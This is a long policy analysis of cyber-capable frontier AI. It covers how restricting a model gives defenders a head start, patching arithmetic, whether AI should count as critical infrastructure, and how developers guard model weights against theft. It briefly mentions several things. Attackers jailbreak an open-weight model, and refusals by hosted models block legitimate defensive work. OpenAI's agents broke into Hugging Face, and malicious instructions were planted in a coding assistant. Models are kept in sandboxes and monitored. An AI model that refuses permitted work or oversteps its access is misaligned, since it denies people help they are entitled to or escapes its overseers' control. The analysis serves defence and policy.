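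The lag also depends on decisions in China. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship without the weights. If other developers do the same, attackers could have to wait longer for the next open-weight model even if US companies change nothing.

Ding and Anderson also reported that the security company CrowdStrike announced in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. In June, a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Together, these reports show that attackers want and use these models, so published models do reach the people restriction is meant to stop. Neither report shows how many attacks would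 have failed without the model, which we would need to know to estimate marginal risk. CrowdStrike's finding also makes it harder to argue that withholding another model of similar ability would protect anyone, since attackers already have DeepSeek's.

### Whether defenders use the head start

Mosk's study is the most direct evidence of what restriction gains the public. He compared disclosures by 13 large US organisations that had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with disclosures by 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models. He used data from October 2025 to September 2026 and asked whether the difference between the groups changed when the programme began.

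Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month on a base of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, by about 150%, so the firms weren't inflating the total with trivial bugs. They don't seem to have been clearing a backlog either, because the typical gap between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32.

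The estimated effect is 120% when the comparison is with Chinese firms, but only about 40% when it is with large firms elsewhere. Chinese firms could use domestic AI models but disclose flaws under stricter national rules, although Mosk found no sign that the rules or their enforcement changed when Glasswing began. The other large firms are more similar to the Glasswing group, but some may have joined the programme in June, so that comparison ends in May, after only two months. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere between the two estimates, and under either one, defenders used the head start.

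Outside researchers, many of whom earn money by reporting flaws to software companies, may have spread the benefit further. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in code from other companies outside China. Some of the decline may have started earlier, but on the whole the researchers seem to have moved to software that Mythos Preview hadn't searched.

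### How a patch reveals the flaw

More disclosures could also help attackers, who can learn from each patch where a flaw was. For the clinic website that let patients read each other's test results, an attacker can see from the newly added check exactly what the old version lacks, so he only has to find clinics that still run it. An AI model that reads code well makes it faster to compare the two versions.

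Earlier research that Mosk cites found that disclosures and patches both increase attacks in the short run, and that attacks on a flaw can rise by several orders of magnitude once it is public. Many users also install patches slowly, so a programme that doubles the number of patches could leave the slowest users worse off.

So far there is no sign that this happened. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, even though total disclosures rose by at least two-thirds. The share of flaws that attackers were already using when the firm disclosed them fell, as one would expect if Mythos Preview was finding flaws that attackers had missed. Mosk considers this fall only suggestive, because just 13 organisations had access. The counts are also small, so they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate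 rise.

However, public exploit code (working demonstrations that anyone can copy) rose by about two-thirds for the Glasswing firms' products, roughly in line with vulnerability disclosures. Attackers may have had more exploits than they had time to use. If AI models let them run attacks with less human effort, they could use more of those exploits.

### How many flaws a head start fixes

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed of patching. Suppose that defenders know about a set of flaws and patch half of the remaining ones every h months. After a head start of L months, the share still open is 2^(−L/h), so the share they have fixed is

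1 − 2^(−L/h)

The numbers below are illustrations, with L set to the two ends of AISI's range. The last row splits the work into two steps, each with a half-life of three months. The software company writes a patch, and the user then installs it.

| Speed of patching | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half the remaining flaws every 3 months | 60% | 80% |
| Half the remaining flaws every 12 months | 21% | 33% |
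| Two steps, each with a half-life of 3 months | 24% | 48% |

With two steps, the share of flaws fixed is 1 − 2^(−L/h) × (1 + (L/h) × ln 2). Adding a second step of the same speed cuts the share fixed after four months from 60% to 24%, because fewer flaws get through both steps in that time. Slow installation can therefore waste most of a head start even when software companies work fast.

Actual patching times vary widely. Mosk has data on flaws reported to software companies by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers. Before the Glasswing firms had Mythos Preview, they fixed 28% of these flaws within 90 days, and the typical fix took about 110 days. Fitting the formula to those two figures gives a half-life of roughly 3.5 to 6.5 months for writing the patch alone. This estimate is optimistic because the data include only flaws that the companies eventually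 fixed.

Companies can patch faster when a flaw is under attack. Research that Mosk cites found that they take a median of 9 days to patch a previously unknown flaw once someone detects an attack on it. Linux distributors are faster still. They shipped fixes for 79% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within 30 days of publication, with a median of one day, but for only 83% within 90 days. Because most fixes came almost at once and the rest took months, a single half-life describes the process poorly.

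All of these figures stop when a patch becomes available. Mosk does not observe whether or when anyone installed the patch, and installation is the step that matters most for a hospital or a water company. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to wait for a device maker's approval and a power company for a planned shutdown, so their patching times are probably closer to the 12-month case than the 3-month one. Some of the US government's cybersecurity plans for critical infrastructure sectors have also gone more than a decade without an update, according to Senator Mark Warner's office, cited in Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise*.

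The formula also assumes that defenders have already found the flaws. Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 firms he studied. The two groups aren't the same, but the difference is so large that many flaws were probably still unfixed. Mosk found no slowdown in fixing published flaws, but he notes that the shortage of repair capacity may affect undisclosed ones instead.

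If a network has ten usable flaws and each independently has an 80% chance of being fixed, the chance that none remain is only about 11% (0.8^10). Fixing 80% of the flaws therefore does not make an organisation 80% safer. More fixes still help, because the attacker has to search longer and has fewer alternative routes.

A restriction benefits the public partly by delaying attacks, whether or not anyone patches. Attacks that would have happened in April happen in September or not at all, and the victims are better off in the meantime. Patching determines how much of the protection lasts after attackers catch up. Most of it could last for browsers and cloud services, which companies can update centrally. For hospitals and utilities, a head start of four to seven months mainly postpones the danger, unless someone also pays to install patches faster.

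### What restriction costs

Much of the harm from restriction falls on defenders outside the chosen group. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its breach because hosted US models had refused its requests. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) observed that a US ban on Chinese models would have removed that option too. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security firm Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in live networks.

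Safeguards on hosted models can have a similar effect on defenders who do have an account. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a separate test from the simulated networks, tests whether models can trigger and patch real bugs in open-source software. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% and Kimi K3 scored 75%. Astra is far better at hacking in other tests, but Vals counts refusals as failures, and refusals probably explain most of the difference. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may therefore get more help from a weaker model that anyone can download.

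Restriction by nationality also harms people well beyond the firms that Anthropic excluded, because it leaves flaws in products that attackers exploit. Chinese firms cannot use Anthropic's models to check their products. Mosk found that the Chinese products attackers exploit are mostly routers and cameras, which the attackers assemble into large networks of infected devices. They can aim such a network at a hospital in any country.

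Nobody has measured the benefits and harms of restriction in the same units. Mosk counts flaws rather than damage, and no comparable count exists of the flaws that excluded defenders would have found. The evidence supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. In the first few months, attackers have nothing as good and the chosen defenders find many serious flaws, so the gain is probably large. Once an open-weight model of similar ability appears, the restriction does little to hinder attackers, but excluded defenders still can't use the restricted model. If Anthropic's comparison with GLM-5.3 is accurate, the restriction on Mythos Preview may have reached that point in August.

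## Testing frontier AI against the definition of critical infrastructure

Restricting a model protects the public mostly in the first few months, so a more lasting legal status for frontier AI has an obvious appeal. The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and the President can add a seventeenth. Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the country's civilian cyber defence agency, to work out how to decide which industries belong on the list. CISA proposed four criteria, which Americans for Responsible Innovation summarises roughly as follows:

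1. The industry is a coherent sector, meaning that its assets, systems or networks provide common functions.
2. Disrupting it would have debilitating effects on security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. There is a governance gap, because existing rules and institutions do not manage its risks adequately.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

The group argued in August 2026 that AI meets all four. Matt Hayden, who used to oversee infrastructure risk at the Department of Homeland Security, and Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, were more cautious in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. They doubt that a new sector with a new lead agency would work well, though neither opposes designating AI as critical infrastructure in principle. Kolasky expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic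 to become critical infrastructure eventually, and Hayden expects the same at least for frontier models.

### A coherent sector

The proposal's AI sector covers every organisation, facility and technology whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. It includes companies that train models, data centres that run them, makers of specialised chips, and platforms that deliver the finished service.

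These businesses depend on one another, but CISA's criterion is a common function, and a chip factory and a chatbot service have quite different functions. The sector's boundary is also hard to draw. The group includes the cables between AI data centres and the power plants on their sites, but not the rest of the grid. Google trains frontier models, but most of its business is in other areas, and a single data centre may run a bank's systems as well as an AI model.

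Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that data centres and cloud infrastructure already fall partly under the communications sector and partly under the information technology sector. Montgomery (2026) added that the government last updated its sector definitions about a decade ago.

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, doubts that AI is infrastructure. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he said the things that make AI work, such as data centres and communications networks, are "probably critical", but that AI itself is derived from them. The same argument would exclude healthcare, which is a critical infrastructure sector even though hospitals can't run without electricity and water.

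A narrower sector of frontier developers and the services that host their models would be easier to justify, because its members sell similar products, rely on the same few cloud companies and face the same thieves.

### Debilitating effects if disrupted

Much of the proposal's evidence on this point is about how widely people use AI. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey it cites, 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. About half of professional programmers use AI tools every day. The US military has used AI tools for real-time targeting in Iran and made Palantir's Maven Smart System a "program of record", a step towards using it across the armed forces.

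People can use a model heavily without depending on it. An official who drafts emails with a chatbot every day can write them without it, only more slowly. To show a debilitating effect, the government would need to know which essential services stop when a model stops, and how soon they could switch to something else. The answers can vary by customer, so the same model can be vital to one and only a convenience to another. Suppose a bank screens payments with one hosted model and can move to another supplier in four hours. A three-day outage would disrupt its screening for four hours, compared with 72 if it had no backup.

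Backups are less useful if they fail together. According to Montgomery, three cloud providers hold 63% of the market, so models from two developers may run in the same buildings. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that industries relying on the same model may suffer the same failure at the same time.

The best evidence of actual harm comes from cloud outages. In October 2025, a configuration fault in one Amazon Web Services region disrupted payment apps, banks, Delta Air Lines and AT&T. The disruption lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. In March 2026, Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the Middle East. One strike caused little disruption, but Montgomery reports that the other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi without transport, food delivery and financial services. Both cases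 show that people depend on data centres, but not how much of the harm came from losing AI, since the same machines also store bank records and process taxi bookings.

An attacker could also corrupt an AI tool and leave it running. In July 2025, someone inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from working. Such an attack does not fit neatly under "incapacity or destruction", because a tool that writes unsafe code is still operating. But the harm could be severe, and the owner would probably have to shut the tool down once someone noticed.

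Large data centres and cloud platforms probably meet this criterion, and the most widely used hosted models may meet it now or soon. Restricted models usually won't, because vetting limits how many organisations depend on them. In the spring of 2026, about 50 organisations were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. If Anthropic's servers had failed for a week, those searches would have paused, but no hospital or bank would have closed. The models that governments most want to restrict therefore tend to fit the definition worst.

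### A governance gap

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no agency has broad enough authority over AI's risks, given how widely AI is spreading. A developer has good commercial reasons to protect its own network, but none to protect the substation that powers its data centre or a rival running models next door.

The government has begun to fill part of this gap without designating anything. On 2 December 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office issued a joint statement on what the newest models can do against encryption. They said they had assessed the danger with the companies involved, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The administration is bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, and chip designers and manufacturers, roughly the sector the group proposes. It is also working with critical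 infrastructure providers, which the statement treats as a separate category.

Space companies and the bioeconomy (industries that make products from living organisms) went through the same process when CISA proposed evaluating both under its four criteria. In 2023 the think tank Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0 recommended designating space systems as critical infrastructure because adversaries had already attacked them and other sectors relied on them. When President Biden renewed the list of sectors in 2024, he added neither. Senior officials said that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate space sector made little sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks "were not unique enough".

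Americans for Responsible Innovation says AI is different from both because it lacks an adequate regulator and faces threats that no other industry does. Its examples are poisoned training data, theft of weights, distillation, and dependence on a handful of models.

The contrast with the bioeconomy is fairly convincing. Poisoned training data and distillation have no close equivalent in older industries, although drug companies also guard secrets and the cloud market is also concentrated. But theft and distillation leave the original model running, so although they make AI unusual, they don't help show that disrupting it would be debilitating.

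The contrast with space is weak. The group attributes the decision not to designate space to existing regulation, but officials said the reason was that space was already part of many sectors. That is at least as true of AI, and the group's own case rests on AI's spread through government, finance, energy and software. Hayden, who took part in the effort to designate space, recalled in CyberScoop that every agency also has to agree on which one is in charge, and AI would face the same obstacle.

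### What designation would bring

Of the four main things designation gives an industry, only incident reporting imposes a duty. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that CISA was still finalising the reporting regulation in September.

| Effect | What it would mean for AI companies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | One agency coordinates federal work with the industry and develops security standards with it | Several departments may want the job |
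| Incident reporting | Under a 2022 law, companies report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | The duty starts only when CISA's regulation takes effect |
| Threat intelligence | Intelligence agencies assess threats to the sector and share what the law allows | Companies still have to act on the warnings |
| Priority for help | Companies get incident response, security software and help to keep operating, often free | The lead agency needs enough staff to provide it |

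Designation may add less to incident reporting than it seems to. CISA's 2024 draft regulation would cover most large companies in any existing sector, so a frontier developer that counts as part of the information technology sector might have to report incidents even without designation.

None of the four effects lets an official stop a company from releasing a model or decide who may hold its weights. The Congressional Research Service describes the sector system as a set of voluntary partnerships, in which much depends on whether private owners are willing to take part and pay for better security. Some sectors have powerful regulators, but their powers come from other laws. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, gets its power to refuse a reactor license from the Atomic Energy Act, and would have that power even if no list of sectors existed.

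The proposal reflects this limit. It mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the President some control over industry for national defence, but only as a way to secure supply chains and speed up construction. It relies on Congress for enforceable security standards. Such standards could make weights harder to steal, but a company that met all of them could still publish its weights.

### CISA as the lead agency

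Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead the new sector. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told CyberScoop that AI will reach so many industries that its lead agency must be able to coordinate across the whole government, as CISA already does. Hayden predicted a turf war because the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles in AI policy under the Trump administration.

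CISA also lost about a third of its workforce between the beginning of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. It had not replaced its chief AI officer, and it did not get Mythos Preview when other agencies first did. One industry source described it as "at the table, not in the game" on AI cyber threats. Montgomery testified that the division that works with industry had reportedly lost as much as 95% of its staff.

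The White House has since changed direction. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported in late November that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. As of a hearing earlier that month, the agency was still nearly 1,000 employees below its January 2025 level, so another 400 would close less than half of the gap even if nobody else left.

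The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also found in 2021 that CISA had never assessed whether its programmes helped the communications sector, which includes part of the data centre industry. Montgomery says the GAO's recommendation to do so was still open in April 2026. Kolasky made a similar point about all 16 sectors, calling them "all over the place" in how they function. AI companies would probably gain something from better threat intelligence, because even a rich developer can't collect its own on foreign spies. It is hard to say how much they would gain from the other support, because nobody has measured how much it helps the sectors that already get it.

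### Single assets and the new councils

CISA is moving its focus away from broad sectors. Andersen told an airport security conference that the agency now concentrates on "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most damage. *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience* (Jamison, 2026) describes the same shift in CISA's work with the Army, which now aims to protect specific defence capabilities instead of whole organisations.

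Government lists of critical assets have a poor record. The Congressional Research Service says the government's National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations separately. Officials later introduced stricter tests based on deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and effects on national security. By May 2021 a separate priority list held 1,404 assets, but CISA and others told government auditors that the results were of little use.

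The stricter tests suit AI better than a sector definition does, because officials would not have to decide whether chip factories and chatbots belong in the same sector. They could ask how many people would die, or how much money the country would lose, if a particular data centre or hosted service went down for a week. The tests work less well for a model than for a building, because a developer can run copies of a model in many places and losing one copy may hardly matter.

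CISA also has a new way to coordinate with AI companies. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council through which sectors had held confidential talks with the government. Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), began in July 2026 with an initial term of two years. It has councils for sectors, industries, regions and problems that affect several sectors. *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop article by a former CISA official, gives AI threats as one possible subject for a cross-sector council. Council meetings can be private, but the public can request records under the Freedom of Information Act.

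Hayden said that ANCHOR-CI also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* describes a narrower power. The director approves the councils, their leaders and their members, and can appoint additional participants. On that description, CISA could already give OpenAI a seat in a confidential discussion, but that would not make OpenAI critical infrastructure under the statute.

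This weakens the case for a new sector, because much of the coordination is now available without one. But the new councils are unproven, and Kolasky told CyberScoop it was an open question whether they would improve on the old arrangement.

Other federal plans from autumn 2026 also do not propose an AI sector. CISA's new strategy includes work on a National Risk Register, according to ExecutiveGov's October summary, *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. On 8 October two House Democrats reintroduced a bill to create an AI security task force inside CISA. The task force would review security work, advise companies and brief Congress twice a year, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*.

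### Designation in the UK and the EU

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Its previous addition was space, in 2015, so it did not share the American view that space was too spread out to be a sector. Designation gave data centre operators a dedicated team of officials, priority access to the security agencies, and coordinated help from the emergency services in a crisis, but it imposed no security duties on them. The government proposed those duties in a separate bill in November 2025, which would regulate most data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt.

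The British definition is broader than the American one. It covers infrastructure whose "loss or compromise" could seriously harm essential services or have a significant impact on national security. The theft of a model's weights is arguably a compromise, so a British minister could make a better legal case for designating a dangerous model. The government designated data centres instead, and the support it offers them is meant to keep services running.

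EU law comes closer to testing dependence directly. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 required member states to identify critical entities in 11 sectors by July 2026. An entity qualifies if it provides an essential service and an incident would significantly disrupt that service. Officials judge the significance of a disruption by how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it, how long an incident could last and whether there are alternatives. Because alternatives matter, losing a supplier would be less significant for the hypothetical bank that can change suppliers in four hours than for the one that can't.

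The directive's digital sector includes cloud and data centre providers but has no category for AI developers. A company that sells access to a hosted model might count as a cloud provider, depending on how national authorities read the definition. The main duties for the digital sector are in a companion law on cybersecurity, the NIS2 Directive, which requires a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and sets fines for breaking its rules. A developer that publishes weights and runs no service for others would be hard to bring under either law, because it would have no service to interrupt.

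### Regimes based on hazard

If the worry is what people could do with a model, laws on dangerous materials and dangerous information are a closer comparison. Three American examples apply under different conditions, and each only partly fits model weights, which can be copied.

**Select biological agents.** The select agent rules cover a list of viruses, bacteria and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. Officials decide what to list based on how deadly and contagious an agent is and whether treatments exist, not on whether anyone depends on it. Laboratories must register, keep inventories, report any theft and get approval before transferring an agent, and the FBI checks the people with access. A similar regime could work for model weights while a few known companies hold them. Pathogens can also multiply, but weights are easier to copy because growing pathogens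 safely requires a laboratory. The rules also don't restrict published genetic sequences. Scientists published the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and it has stayed public even though the reconstructed virus is on the list. Published weights would likewise stay public even if the model were listed.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel is **Restricted Data**. It is secret from the moment someone creates it, without an official having to classify it, unless the government releases it. The rule can apply even to people who have never worked for the government. Holders need a clearance and a reason to know, and disclosure can be a crime. Of the three regimes, this one fits model weights most closely, because it controls information wherever it is stored. But it is also the harshest on ordinary commerce, and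 it is hard to enforce once information gets out. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

**Chemical facilities.** From 2007 until Congress let it lapse in July 2023, a federal programme applied to sites that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals. The sites reported what they held, and the government decided which were high-risk. High-risk sites had to assess their weaknesses, carry out a security plan and accept inspections. These planning duties would suit a data centre that stores model weights, and the programme covered theft as well as sabotage and attacks meant to release the chemicals. The quantity threshold would not carry over, because a plant becomes less dangerous when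 it stores less chlorine, whereas a thief needs only one copy of a model, however many the developer deletes.

The chemical programme also shows that designation does little by itself. Chemicals remained one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors after the programme lapsed. CISA can still offer plants advice, but it can no longer use the programme to make them write a security plan or let an inspector in, because the law about hazards that gave it those powers has lapsed.

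Regulating AI as a hazard would require a trigger based on a model's tested abilities, duties for everyone who holds the weights, and a rule for transferring them. These measures would not recover the weights of a model that is already public, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

### Whether a cyber threshold can be enough

A model can earn OpenAI's "Critical" rating without meeting the legal definition of "critical infrastructure", and vice versa. GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardened network is good evidence for OpenAI's rating, but it isn't evidence that any essential service would stop without Astra.

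The best argument for linking capability thresholds to critical infrastructure status concerns defence. If attackers use strong models, hospitals and banks may come to need equally strong ones to detect intrusions and repair software, and losing such a model during an attack could be debilitating. This is plausible, and a cyber threshold would help identify which models could play this role. But a model would qualify because hospitals and banks relied on it, so an equally capable model that nobody had deployed would not qualify.

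Under the US definition, the government would have to show dependence separately. It could start by asking operators of essential services which models they use, what happens when each one fails and how long switching takes. It could then check the answers with drills, because a hospital that believes it can switch models in four hours may need two days.

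## Protecting model weights from theft

A model can be worth stealing even if no hospital or bank depends on it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without identity checks, filters or usage logs, remove its refusal training, and publish the result. The developer's limits on release then restrict only the people willing to follow them. A thief can also steal the weights long before the model is tested or released, because developers save copies throughout training. The early copies have had no refusal training to remove.

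Theft also weakens a common argument for building these models quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. If such a state can copy the weights of models from Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, it gets the trained models without paying for the training, and being ahead no longer helps much.

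### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out the usual scale for weight security. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
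| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

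A security level applies to the whole organisation, so one careless administrator can lower a company's level even if its encryption is excellent.

The dollar figures date from before AI models could carry out long attacks by themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's hardened test network cost $168, so a level 2 budget would now pay for 59 runs. That network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the figure doesn't show what breaking into a frontier developer would cost. But attacks that took ten specialists in 2024 may now take fewer, and a company that reached level 3 then may need stronger defences to stay there.

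### Fewer copies, fewer people and locked hardware

RAND's simplest recommendation is to store the weights in fewer places. Researchers like to have a copy near the machines they are using, and a popular service runs copies in many data centres. Each copy must be guarded and monitored separately, so the developer should keep them on a small number of closely watched systems. Most employees can do their work by sending requests to the model, as customers do, without access to the weights.

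When employees need access to the weights, the company can require a second person to approve each access, so a bribed or blackmailed employee can't act alone. Background checks and monitoring also help against insiders. Physical security matters because a terabyte drive fits in a coat pocket. Guards, searches and locked server cabinets protect against someone who steals the weights without using the network.

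Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt model weights to calculate with them, and on an ordinary server an administrator could then read them from memory. Confidential computing mostly prevents this. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, so an intruder who controls the server sees only encrypted data. The chip receives the decryption key only after proving that it is running approved software.

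This protection has limits too. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that attackers can infer secrets such as encryption keys from a data centre's sounds and changes in its power use. It cites RAND's finding that defending against such attacks needs industry-wide research that remains underdeveloped.

### How long a theft takes

Weights are valuable and also very large, and the second fact helps the defender. Take a model with a trillion parameters (another name for weights) stored at one byte each. The file is 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte. If S is the size of the file and r is the rate at which data can leave, the time to copy it out is

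t = S / r

A thief could send a 1-terabyte file of model weights over a connection of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second in about 13 minutes. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfer would take about 11.6 days. The thief could also shrink the file first, for example by storing each weight in half a byte, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

| Outbound limit | Full file (1 terabyte) | Shrunk file (half a terabyte) |
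|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 58 days |

The limit only slows a thief down, so someone still has to detect and stop the theft before the transfer finishes. If a company expects to need T days to notice an intruder, it should set the limit r below S / T, where S is the size of the file the thief must send. For 30 days and the full file, that is about 386 kilobytes a second, or half that if the thief first shrinks the file by half. A company that catches the thief on the third day of an 11.6-day transfer has lost about a quarter of the file, which is not a working model.

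Outbound data is hard to limit because a hosted model's answers are themselves data. At roughly 4 bytes per token, a limit of 1 megabyte a second allows 250,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 5,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each, far fewer than a popular service handles. The company could run many sites with a limit on each, but every site would have a copy of the weights. Someone who got into ten sites could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in little more than a day, so the company also has to monitor the total data leaving all sites.

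The limit also slows the developer's own transfers. Sending a new model to a second data centre at 1 megabyte a second would take 11.6 days, so the developer needs a faster, tightly controlled route for approved transfers, which it must also guard. These controls are much easier to run on a training cluster with no customers, where very little data needs to leave.

Limits on outbound data don't protect small secrets. A document explaining a new training method might be one megabyte, which can be sent out in a second. It could save a competitor months of work, so companies have to protect research notes by controlling who can read them.

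### Where the companies stood in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outbound data. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is close to RAND's level 3. OpenAI also tightened its security that year. The Financial Times reported in July that the company kept proprietary technology on offline systems, used fingerprint checks in parts of its offices and blocked outside connections unless staff had approved them.

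The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale to recommend level 2 for models with dangerous cyber abilities and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Level 2 is meant to stop one professional with a few weeks and $10,000. That seems low for a model that could help a thief break into hardened networks, especially since foreign intelligence services would be among the most interested buyers.

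These are mostly companies' descriptions of their own plans, and they provide little evidence about whether the plans work. Even companies that take security seriously make ordinary mistakes. According to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*, the existence of Anthropic's Mythos model became public in March 2026 because a wrongly configured publishing system exposed internal documents. The documents contained no weights, and a publishing system should have no access to them.

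### The announcements of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes him as wanting time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Alignment here means making the model behave as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

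Anthropic delayed training its latest frontier model by six weeks to address security, although *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described this as a delay to the model's release. Anthropic had separately held back some finished models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. Delaying training protects against theft better than delaying release, because weights that don't exist yet can't be stolen.

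Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* gives the fullest account of Anthropic's security work. The company has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write.

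The figure of 18,000 is hard to interpret because it includes no breakdown by severity, and some of the issues may have been in systems unconnected to the weights. Still, a leading developer had a very large number of flaws in its own systems, and Amodei said the scale was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Replacing outside software removes suppliers whom an attacker could compromise, but the replacement code can introduce new flaws. In a 2026 survey cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a fifth of organisations reported serious vulnerabilities from AI-generated code.

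Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It also found that Anthropic had already told investors, in its share prospectus of 26 October, that it had put off pre-training a new base model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights. This is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches accepts, but it is no evidence that the new defences work. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access", and they could in principle inspect the defences without permission to copy the weights, so the inspection need not create new insiders of the dangerous kind.

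The Chinese article *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced on the same day that they would slow down to strengthen weight security and alignment. This is right about Anthropic but probably wrong about OpenAI. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published one proposing limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, and safeguards that developers must have before passing each capability threshold. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises OpenAI's essay without mentioning any new work on weights. The closest it comes is a reminder that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work.

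OpenAI's other statements from the period are mainly about containing models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, lists securing the company's research environments among its new safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes sandboxes for models during research, close monitoring in internal use, and protections against misuse after release. Isolating a model from the internet also makes its weights harder to steal remotely, but it doesn't stop an employee from copying them onto a drive.

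Developers that publish their weights also need security, because a theft before release would take away their choice of whether to publish a model. 程 reports that DeepSeek's new risk policy promises to protect its models and infrastructure against unauthorised release and theft of parameters.

### Distillation

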